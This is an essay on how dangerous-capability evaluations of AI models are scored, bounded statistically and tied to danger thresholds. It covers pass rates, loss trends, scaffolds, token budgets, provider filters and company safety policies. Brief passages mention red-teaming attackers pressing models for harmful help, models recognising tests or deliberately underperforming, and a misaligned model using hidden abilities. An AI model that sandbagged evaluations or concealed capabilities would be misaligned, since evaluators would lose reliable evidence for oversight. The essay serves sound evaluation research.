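Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the independence assumption is false. They also acknowledge that a model's error rate varies from token to token. They keep both simplifications because the resulting curves still resemble the published ones. That is reasonable for explaining the shape of a curve, but riskier for estimating how often a model will complete a particular task.

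Mistakes often cluster. Suppose a model understands 90% of the tasks in a test completely and the rest not at all, so that it gets every step right in the first group and every step wrong in the second. Its accuracy per step is 90%, the same as in the second row of the table, but its pass rate is 90% rather than 4%. A model that made exactly three mistakes in every attempt would also have 90% accuracy per step, but it would never pass. The same accuracy per step is therefore compatible with any pass rate from 0% to 90%, and evaluators need to know how the mistakes are distributed to narrow that range.

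Steps also differ in difficulty. If 29 steps almost always succeed and one succeeds 5% of the time, the average accuracy is about 97%. Putting that average into the formula gives a pass rate of 37%, but the true rate is about 5%, because the hard step causes nearly all the failures. This is why test designers look for bottlenecks.

An agent can also notice a mistake and fix it, which the formula doesn't account for. If it can tell when a step has failed and gets one more independent try, 90% accuracy per step becomes 99%, and the pass rate over 30 steps rises from 4% to 74%. This has the same effect as cutting errors tenfold, though the model is no more accurate on its first try. In the ABC-Bench experiment with a laboratory robot, the human assistant did something similar by passing the robot's error messages back to the model until the script ran.

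### When the harm needs every step

One reply to the mirage argument is that its mathematics is correct but not relevant to safety. Suppose a weapon takes 30 steps to make and a mistake at any step ruins it. An attacker who gets 27 steps right has no working weapon, but would score 90% on edit distance and zero on an all-or-nothing measure. On this view, the all-or-nothing score is the correct one, and the pass rate's rise from 4% to 74% is a real seventeenfold increase in the chance of harm, even if the loss fell smoothly.

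I find no conflict between this reply and the experiments.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked whether researchers can forecast a jump, and they acknowledge that the best metric arguably depends on what people care about. If causing the harm requires every step to succeed, the pass rate describes the danger and a smoother measure gives earlier warning. An improvement from 80% to 90% accuracy per step would not show up in the pass rate, but evaluators could see from it that the steep part of the curve is close.

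It is less clear how many real harms fit this all-or-nothing model. Some steps in an attack have several solutions, and some mistakes are visible and easy to correct. An attacker may also be able to retry after a failure, so the chance of success in one attempt understates the chance over many. The model fits best where errors stay hidden until the end and each attempt uses up something scarce.

### Where the cutoff falls

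Many tasks have no natural point at which work becomes a success. A written plan can be better or worse, so evaluators choose the grade that counts as a pass. The effect of that choice is easiest to see in a test of harmless work. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 77 everyday digital tasks, such as choosing products, planning trips and doing research for a business. An AI judge scored each part of the result from 1 to 5, and the overall score was a weighted average. An agent passed a task if it scored at least 85% overall and at least 3 on every part.

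The researchers then changed the cutoff without changing the work or its grades. Across 1,463 runs by 19 combinations of model and agent software, the pass rate was 53.9% with a cutoff of 75%, 31.7% with 85% and 7.4% with 95%. A reader who saw only one of these figures could conclude that agents usually succeed at everyday work or that they hardly ever do. Dropping the rule about individual parts at the 85% cutoff raised the pass rate by only a third of a percentage point.

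The ranking of the agents was much steadier. At cutoffs between 75% and 90%, it correlated at 0.94 or more with the ranking at 85%. But the gap between two agents could change a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 66 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 48 at the lowest cutoff, but each passed nine at the highest. A pass rate can also hide differences that a graded score would show. For example, one agent ranked seventeenth by average score but eighth by pass rate.

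A stable ranking doesn't help much in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because evaluators usually want to know whether a model is above or below some absolute level, and that part of the result depends most on the cutoff. Where graders mark a hazardous protocol against a rubric, publishing the distribution of marks alongside the pass rate would show how many failures were near misses.

### Predicting pass rates from smaller models

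If scoring hides a smooth trend, researchers may be able to recover it by transforming the scores. OpenAI tried this with GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems scored by running the code. According to its 2023 report, the company based its predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and registered them before GPT-4's training was complete. It found that the logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems, followed an approximate power law in computing power.

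The 30-step example suggests why the logarithm helps. The pass rate in that example is exp(−30 × loss), so its logarithm is −30 times the loss and changes smoothly if the loss does. OpenAI divided all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty. Its predictions were very accurate for the group it displayed and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

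The method needs small models that succeed at least occasionally, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore restricted the analysis to problems that every model solved at least once, given many tries. This restriction is serious for hazardous tasks, because evaluators most want a forecast while every existing model still fails. Running an agent a thousand times in the hope of one success is feasible for a short programming problem, but much less practical for a task that takes hours.

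Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from scale for a different reason. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024; "downstream" means performance on tests rather than loss), Schaeffer and another group of colleagues traced the calculation from the probability of the correct answer to the final score. They found that each step weakened the relationship with scale, mainly because a multiple-choice score depends on whether the correct option gets a higher probability than a few specific wrong ones, whose probabilities also change as models grow.

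Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong option 5%, with the rest on text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives them 30% and 35%. The loss on the correct answer has fallen from 2.3 to 1.2, but the mark has gone from right to wrong. To forecast the mark, researchers would also have to forecast how much probability the wrong options will get. This matters because developers have relied heavily on automatically graded questions in their biological evaluations.

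### Milestones and expert help

For long agent tasks, evaluators have tried to estimate success rates too low to observe directly. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used two methods. In the milestone method, they divided a task into stages, started the agent on each from a prepared state, and multiplied the stages' success rates. In the expert best-of-N method, a human expert steered the agent through the task by choosing the best of several continuations the agent had written. The researchers then lowered their estimate of the agent's unaided success rate to account for this help.

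*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) revisits one of the milestone results. The task had four milestones, and two early Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues combined each model's 40 failures into an upper estimate of less than 1 in 2,700 for the chance of completing the whole task. If an agent had instead failed the whole task 40 times, the same kind of calculation would give about 1 in 12. Nearly all of the difference comes from assuming that the milestones' success rates can be multiplied.

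That assumption can fail for stages just as it does for individual steps. Suppose half of an agent's runs take a good approach and complete both stages of a task, while the other half complete neither. Each stage has a 50% success rate, so multiplying the rates gives an estimate of 25% for the whole task, but the agent completes it half the time. The prepared states may also not resemble the situations the agent reaches by itself, as *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* points out.

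Axel Højmark and colleagues tested both methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), on tasks where they could also measure the true success rate. Both methods gave less variable estimates than counting successes, but the estimates were biased. The milestone method underestimated the success rate on many realistic tasks. Expert best-of-N underestimated it on all of them, and by more, which the researchers attributed to the way it discounts the expert's help. Underestimates are the wrong kind of error for a safety test because they make a model look less capable than it is. Milestones are still useful for showing where an agent gets stuck, even if nobody multiplies the results into an overall estimate.

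### What the loss of recent models shows

Loss is itself a candidate for tracking frontier progress. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss measurements and proposed that developers use loss to compare models and inform shared safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) says the methods developers add later mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text.

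*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis by the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of code from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Pass/fail results could hardly have shown this change so clearly, especially on tests where the models were already scoring near zero or near the maximum.

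The cause is open to dispute. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line partly reflects OpenAI catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also notes that the figures rest on little test data and may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Loss is even harder to compare between companies, because their models differ in training data as well as in tokens. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided loss when comparing models trained on different datasets and accepted noisier results from a set of mostly multiple-choice tests.

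A larger limitation is that loss covers only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to solve problems and use tools. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that loss doesn't depend on this later stage. Models with similar loss can therefore differ widely in capability. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

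In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at Aether, estimated how much progress pretraining loss doesn't measure. He used the pretraining loss and release date of 19 open-weight reasoning models to predict their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the overall rate of 13.3 points for the best open models. He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models, but it suggests that capabilities can improve while loss stays the same.

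A loss can also break its trend when broader measures of capability do not. In 2026 this happened with OpenAI's loss and two broad capability indices. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. If so, two models with the same loss could perform differently on a hard task depending on how much they can write before answering.

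Even with a perfect measure of general ability, we would not know how it relates to performance on particular tasks. The overfeed.news summary *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, those figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the right next token. We could not infer from the 47% figure that the model would produce new mathematics. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but the summary doesn't name any. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

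Averaging loss over all the text makes the problem worse for hazardous skills, which may involve very little of it. If one token in 100,000 concerned laboratory work with dangerous viruses, and a model's loss on those tokens fell from 2 to 1, the model would predict such text much better. But its average loss would fall by only 0.00001, far too little to notice beside even the slower of METR's two trends. OpenAI's test set consists of its own code, so it may contain no such text. A sharp fall in loss is a good reason to rerun the dangerous-capability tests, but evaluators still have to run them to find out which hazardous tasks the model can do.

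## If a model fails the test, has the capability been ruled out?

A failed test doesn't by itself rule out a capability. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have been unlucky, run out of budget, worked with poor tools or refused the task. Evaluators can calculate how much to allow for bad luck. The other causes are harder to exclude because they can spoil every attempt in the same way, in which case repeating the test won't reveal them.

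### Bad luck

If a model has the same chance p of passing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. A model that passes half the time would fail all ten attempts about once in 1,000 tests, so after ten failures evaluators can safely exclude a pass rate that high. They can't exclude a pass rate of 2%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten attempts in 82% of tests.

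The exact 95% upper bound is the pass rate at which an unbroken run of failures would have a probability of only 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 for n attempts gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the pass rate | Chance that a model with a 2% pass rate fails them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 90% |
| 10 | 26% | 82% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | almost zero |

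With 30 or more attempts, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and medical researchers use it to bound the risk of complications that no patient has had yet. Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026).

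The 26% figure is an upper bound on the model's pass rate, not an estimate of it. Ten failures are too few to exclude a rate that high.

A clean test record is weaker evidence against rare events than against common ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for tests that count harmful answers, and the same arithmetic applies to passes on a hazardous task. If 520 attempts produce no harmful answers, the result favours a true rate of 1 in 200 over 1 in 100 by about 14 to 1, but it favours 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 by only 1.3 to 1. Kaur concludes that tests of ordinary size give good evidence against common harms, but that no practical number of attempts would be enough for sufficiently rare ones.

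### An attacker who tries again

Whether a 2% pass rate is dangerous depends partly on how many attempts an attacker gets. Researchers call the chance of at least one pass in k attempts pass@k, and for independent attempts it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With a 2% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 87%.

If the true pass rate is at the upper bound, n attempts have a 5% chance of all failing, so they have a 95% chance of producing at least one pass. A hundred failures in testing therefore can't rule out a 95% chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that this attacker's chance is below 10%, evaluators would need about 2,800 attempts without a pass.

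Retries help an attacker most when they take little effort and success is obvious, as in breaking into a computer system. They help less with laboratory protocols, because someone who generated 100 would still have to find out which worked.

The formula also applies to one task at a time. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of passing on each attempt at half the tasks in a test, and no chance on the other half. Its average pass rate is 2%. With 100 attempts at each task, it would solve about 49% of the tasks, but applying the formula to the average would predict 87%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) adds that the formula assumes fresh attempts, so it doesn't cover an agent that uses feedback from one attempt to improve the next.

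Simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) show that putting the pass rate from a short test into the formula for pass@k gives a biased estimate. A better estimator, from Chen and colleagues (2021), calculates the share of all possible groups of k existing attempts that contain at least one pass. This needs at least k attempts per task. To predict pass@k for more attempts than were made, Kazdan and colleagues model how difficulty varies across tasks and make more attempts at the hardest ones. Their predictions came much closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem. But the method relies partly on passes on easier tasks for information about the hard ones, so it helps little when the model passes no tasks.

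### Error bars for small tests

Many evaluations report a single pass rate over a set of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing a standard error with each score. For pass/fail questions, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed pass rate and n is the number of questions. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of s, so a model that passes 50 of 100 questions would have an interval of roughly 40% to 60%.

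A model that passes none would have an interval of zero width, as if the evaluators were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object to the method partly for this reason. They also found in simulations that its intervals are generally too narrow on small tests. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. They recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For ten failures in ten attempts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from zero to 28%. They consider the exact method too cautious in general, although in a safety test it is better to be too cautious than not cautious enough.

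Related questions widen the margin of error further, because a model that misunderstands a laboratory protocol may fail every question about it. Miller found that correcting for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test, which is equivalent to having about a ninth as many independent questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the corrected confidence intervals are unreliable on small tests, and they prefer a Bayesian model that represents the clusters directly.

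Repeated attempts at the same task form a cluster too. If an agent fails ten tasks ten times each, evaluators can't treat the results as 100 independent failures and claim an upper bound of 3% for tasks of that kind. They have tried only ten tasks, so they can't claim an upper bound below 26% on the share of similar tasks the agent can do.

In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST published guidance on this problem, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The guidance uses statistical models that also estimate how difficult each question is. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, it separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. Ruling out a capability requires the general figure, because an attacker won't be limited to the questions in the test.

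### The same model with better tools

Error bars don't account for flaws in the test setup. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) describes a measured success rate as a property of "the stated configuration, rather than an intrinsic property of the model". The configuration includes the model's instructions, tools and budget, and the software that connects them, which researchers call a scaffold or harness.

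Changing the scaffold can turn a failure into a pass. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. Researchers on another project, Naptime, then built a better scaffold for the same model. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. An evaluator who had relied on the 5% result would have badly underestimated what the model could do for an attacker with good tools.

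A low score can also come from a simple configuration error. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a run of SecEval, a cybersecurity quiz, on GPT-5.4. The quiz limited answers to five tokens, but the service that supplied the model required a limit of at least 16, so it rejected all 2,189 questions. The scoring program stored the error messages as answers and picked out stray letters from A to D in them, which produced a reported accuracy of 0.3%. With the limit raised to 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

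A score of 0.3% on a multiple-choice quiz should make evaluators suspect a broken setup, since guessing would do better. On a hacking task, guessing scores zero, so a broken setup and an incapable model produce the same result.

An extra hour spent improving a test setup may be more useful than an extra thousand attempts. In Kaur's example, a skilled red-team campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign would then be as informative as about 4,400 clean answers on a fixed test designed to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. However, nobody knows how often a campaign would succeed against a new model if it were dangerous. Evaluators can measure how well their methods worked on earlier models, but the new one may respond to different methods.

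### Tokens and time

An agent that runs out of tokens fails, even if it was close to a solution. The AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares a tight token budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. The researchers ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, two of them in cybersecurity. On the other five, they allowed between 10 and 1,000 times the usual number of tokens. They also let the models summarise their earlier work when it grew too long, and submit more than one answer.

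Larger token budgets substantially improved results on several of the benchmarks, including those in cybersecurity. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Evaluators who use a budget that was adequate for last year's model can therefore miss more of what this year's model can do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting the score against the number of tokens used. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the evaluators haven't found the model's limit.

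More tokens don't always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a substantially larger token budget made a negligible difference to one model's success rate on Cybench, the set of competition hacking puzzles. When success rate stays flat as the budget grows, that is better evidence that the model lacks the capability than a single low score. It still isn't conclusive, because McFadyen and colleagues warn that the curve can also flatten because of a time limit, a cap on the number of turns or the way the agent handles a long history.

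The right budget depends on the attacker in the threat model. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the expensive end of the curve shows what a well-resourced group could achieve, and the cheap end shows what people with little money could. A model that fails on a lone amateur's budget might succeed on a criminal organisation's.

### How Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how one developer tries to avoid these errors. Training produces a series of snapshots, or saved versions of the model, and the final one isn't necessarily the best at every task. Anthropic ran its automated tests of chemical and biological capabilities on several snapshots and on a helpful-only version. It reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's maximum capability.

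The models had tools and a suitable scaffold, and in most tests they could reason at length before answering. Staff studied the failures and rewrote the prompts to address them. Human trials and expert red-teaming take longer, so Anthropic ran those on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. It relied on the automated tests to show that this snapshot was about as capable as the final model.

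The highest of several scores is likely to be a little too high, because each score contains some luck. For a rule-out, this is the safer direction for an error, since it makes the model look more capable. But taking the highest score can't correct a weakness that all the versions share, such as a poor scaffold or a small budget.

The system card gives an example of how much the scaffold can matter. In one AI research task, the model has to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic treats a 200-fold speedup as equivalent to eight hours of human work. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell just short of that mark with the standard scaffold, at 190-fold, but reached 427-fold with an experimental one. That was slightly better than the 399-fold speedup the newer model, Mythos Preview, reached with the standard scaffold.

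Budget is also a concern in a test that Anthropic ran with the company Dyno Therapeutics. The model receives a small set of measurements, predicts how well other RNA sequences will function, and designs new ones. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the leading edge of the field and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Each model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens. Mythos Preview's average over eight attempts beat at least three-quarters of the people in both prediction and design, but it didn't beat the best person in either.

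Anthropic used the same limits for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and outside reviewers of the public evidence objected. They estimated that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, pricing a million tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at roughly $150 to $250 an hour. The estimate is rough, since those prices alone would give a ratio of 6 to 15 for people who used all their time. A difference in cost also doesn't show that the model would have done better with more tokens. The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the budget, show how the score changes with it, or justify the current one. They still agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed the threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons.

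Anthropic acknowledges that its process isn't foolproof. Late in the evaluation of Mythos Preview, it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities.

### Refusals and empty replies

Testing a helpful-only model solves part of the refusal problem, but that version may not be the strongest at every task. In an Anthropic test that involved completing a hidden side task, the helpful-only version did slightly worse than the normal one. Testing both versions and using the higher score reduces the risk of underestimating the capability.

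Anthropic also used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to search 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability evaluations for signs of refusal or poor effort, and a researcher reviewed the 20 it flagged. The tested model had refused outright in one, and in five it had refused only after submitting an answer, so its score wasn't affected. None of the 20 came from the helpful-only version.

Outside testers often have to reach a model through the provider's filter, which can remove an answer without leaving any message. A tester who receives an empty reply can't tell whether the model refused, failed or gave a correct answer that the filter removed.

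In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is by testing 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology through the providers' ordinary services. The test included a multiple-choice quiz on the models' knowledge and a series of five-round conversations in which an automated attacker pressed the model for harmful help. For three Claude models, 67.8% to 78.6% of the turns in these conversations came back empty. Jin and colleagues attribute this to filtering by the provider, because the replies disappeared before reaching them, without an error message.

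An empty reply counts as a wrong answer in the knowledge quiz, but in the conversations it counts as a valid refusal and earns nearly full marks for safety. A filter that removes replies can therefore make a model look both less knowledgeable and safer than it is. For example, if a model knew 90% of the quiz answers and a filter removed a fifth of its replies at random, it would score 72%.

To separate the model's effect from the filter's, Jin and colleagues also scored only the conversations with no empty turns. Claude Opus 4's defence score fell from 89.9 to 69.4 out of 100, while those of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.8 stayed near 99. The filter had raised Claude Opus 4's score much more than the other two, although the conversations with no empty turns may not be typical of the rest.

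Testers who want to know what the model can do therefore need to switch off the filter as well as use a helpful-only model. They should also report empty replies separately from wrong answers and visible refusals.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, or deliberately perform below its ability. Evaluators look for signs of either, but finding none doesn't prove that the score reflects the model's full ability.

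### What outsiders can check

Some of the assumptions behind ruling out a capability are easy to check. If a developer publishes the number of tasks, attempts and passes, anyone can recalculate the bound. If it also shares the transcripts, outsiders can see whether the model received the questions, refused them or ran out of tokens. A working solution or a successful human attempt shows that the task was possible.

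Outside evaluators need more access to check the elicitation. They need to rerun the test with a larger budget, different tools and a helpful-only model, and to know what the developer has already tried. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often get only days. AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Those who can test only the public product may also face request limits, which can leave them with too few attempts for a statistically meaningful result. Charnock and colleagues recommend letting evaluators see the model's written reasoning, which can help them tell a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real lack of capability. In some cases, they also recommend deeper access, including permission to train the model further.

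Barnett and Thiergart object to rule-outs in general because even full access wouldn't let anyone verify that the elicitation was as good as possible. But they accept that a weaker standard might be enough for misuse, where evaluators only have to find everything an attacker could get the model to do. Evaluators may have an advantage over attackers because they can use helpful-only versions of the model and further training that attackers lack. They lose that advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights or somebody steals them, and a government with large resources might outdo them anyway. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluations met even this weaker standard when they wrote their paper in 2024. The standard also wouldn't cover a misaligned model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had managed to bring out.

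The test results don't establish other premises, such as whether an attacker needs the tested skill at all. The claim can also go out of date, because an attacker next year can give the same model tools that didn't exist when the evaluators tested it. A developer that relies on a rule-out therefore has to repeat the test as elicitation improves, even if the model hasn't changed.

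## How is the danger threshold set?

To set a danger threshold, the developer first describes the capability threshold in words. Evaluators then decide which test results to treat as a sign that a model is above or below it. The cutoff on a test is only an estimate of where the threshold lies, so a model can be above one and below the other.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model can cross the threshold for AI research by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. One of the tests is CoBench, in which the model has to find the root causes of technical problems that Anthropic has already solved. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased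 model known as Model 2 scored 62.8%.

The 85% line doesn't follow from the wording of the threshold, because a model might diagnose most past problems and still be bad at deciding which ones are worth working on. The line is also harder to reach than it would be on the full set of problems, because Anthropic left out those that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, solved reliably.

Instead of capability thresholds, developers could use the risk or compute thresholds described in an issue brief on biology from the Frontier Model Forum. Risk thresholds give the unacceptable likelihood or severity of an outcome as a number, and compute thresholds give an amount of computing power used in training. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two, because nobody can measure the risk of an attack directly, and computing power is easy to measure but is a poor guide to biology in particular.

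### The thresholds of three companies

OpenAI sets out its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework. The table compares their 2025 editions with Anthropic's current policy on biological and chemical weapons.

| Company and edition | Help with known weapons | Help with novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | CB-2: can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop and use a new weapon |
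| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN uplift 1: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No separate level |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Anthropic also used that label until February 2026, when it dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds. Its older CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 thresholds correspond roughly to CB-1 and CB-2. The post *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* pairs Anthropic's thresholds with OpenAI's High and Critical levels.

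Each definition needs a baseline to compare the model with. For CB-2, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world where the best AI models are those of 2023, and OpenAI's High level uses the tools available in 2021. A fixed date keeps the baseline from changing as models improve. If evaluators compared each model only with its predecessor, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous capability without any single model appearing to add much.

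None of these definitions contains a test score. They rely on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", which evaluators have to turn into numbers.

### Drawing the line at expert level

One method is to give experts the same test and set the threshold at their score. The reasoning is that a model can't replace an expert if it does worse than experts at the work. This method most closely matches the wording of CB-2, which is about replacing specialists.

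The result depends on which experts the evaluators choose and which of the experts' scores they use. In the RNA design test that Anthropic ran with Dyno Therapeutics, Mythos Preview beat at least three-quarters of the 57 human participants but not the best of them. It would therefore exceed a threshold set at the median score but not one set at the top score. Anthropic describes the specialists in CB-2 as "world-leading" and suggests there are hundreds of them, which favours a threshold near the top.

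A poor baseline also puts the threshold in the wrong place. The biologists who took ABC-Bench probably scored low partly because they had to work in code. A threshold set at their score would be easy for a model to pass, and passing it would be weak evidence that the model could do a biologist's job.

### Working back from the harm

Evaluators can also start from the harm and calculate how much uplift a model would have to give before the added risk became unacceptable. Anthropic did something like this for Claude Opus 4 when it looked for a fivefold improvement. The score needed to meet such a ratio depends heavily on the comparison group. People with only the internet scored 25%, so the threshold was 125%, but it would have been 50% if they had scored 10%.

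Deciding how much uplift is too much is harder. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains estimates that could be used to try to calculate this limit for novel weapons. In Mowshowitz's account of them, each potential attacker has a 1–10% chance of making a serious attempt, each attempt has a 1–10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19, and a successful weapon has a 5–20% chance per decade of being used, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each attacker, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 500. He cites overall estimates of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which are ten times as high at both ends and would fit about ten potential attackers.

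In this calculation, a model that doubled an attacker's chance of success would double the risk. A developer that had decided how much risk to tolerate could therefore work out how much uplift would push the risk past that limit if the estimates were closer together, but they differ by a factor of 400. If the limit were 1 in 100 per decade, the high estimate would already exceed it. With the low figures, the risk would stay below it even if a model made every attempt succeed.

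Mowshowitz thinks several inputs are far too low, especially the chance of accidental release. He also expects more attackers to try if they believe they can succeed, so uplift would raise the probability of an attempt as well as the probability of success.

### Safety margins

Because a model can become more capable after the tests, developers want an alarm that goes off before it reaches the threshold.

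Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold scale-up away from danger. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the buffer, and that it couldn't predict a buffer with confidence using its techniques. It had relied on rough predictions instead, and thought that doing so posed minimal risk at the time. It then dropped the figure from the policy.

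A fixed buffer is hard to get right because a sixfold scale-up might leave a pass rate near zero or raise it most of the way to the maximum.

An easier task can serve as the margin instead. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model that couldn't complete a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours was considered too weak to have crossed either threshold for AI research. Anthropic also promised to consider full testing again after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in tools and tuning. If a model was just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than those amounts. Google DeepMind similarly sets alert thresholds on its tests, which a model should reach before it reaches the dangerous level.

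An easier task can give early warning only until a model passes it. Evaluators then have to test for the real threshold, where their evidence may be much weaker. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

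### When the line falls inside the error bar

Even when the threshold is precise, sampling error may leave the result unclear. On AusClinBench, a medical test, 127 correct answers out of 137 is a score of 92.7%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of 87.1% to 96.0%. That score would be below a threshold of 95%, but the interval extends above it.

With 137 questions, the whole confidence interval is below the 95% threshold only if the model gets 125 or fewer right, and above it only if the model gets at least 136 right. The ten scores from 126 to 135 are inconclusive. The test would need about 345 questions for a score of 92.7% to be clearly below the threshold.

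A developer still has to act on an inconclusive result, so it needs a rule for whether to add safeguards by default. With 127 correct answers, safeguards are required if the rule is to add them unless the model is clearly below the threshold, but not if the rule is to add them only when the model is clearly above it. In this range, the choice of rule would matter more than moving the threshold by a percentage point or two.

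The interval also covers only the uncertainty from which questions were in the test, not the larger uncertainty about whether 95% was the right threshold.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

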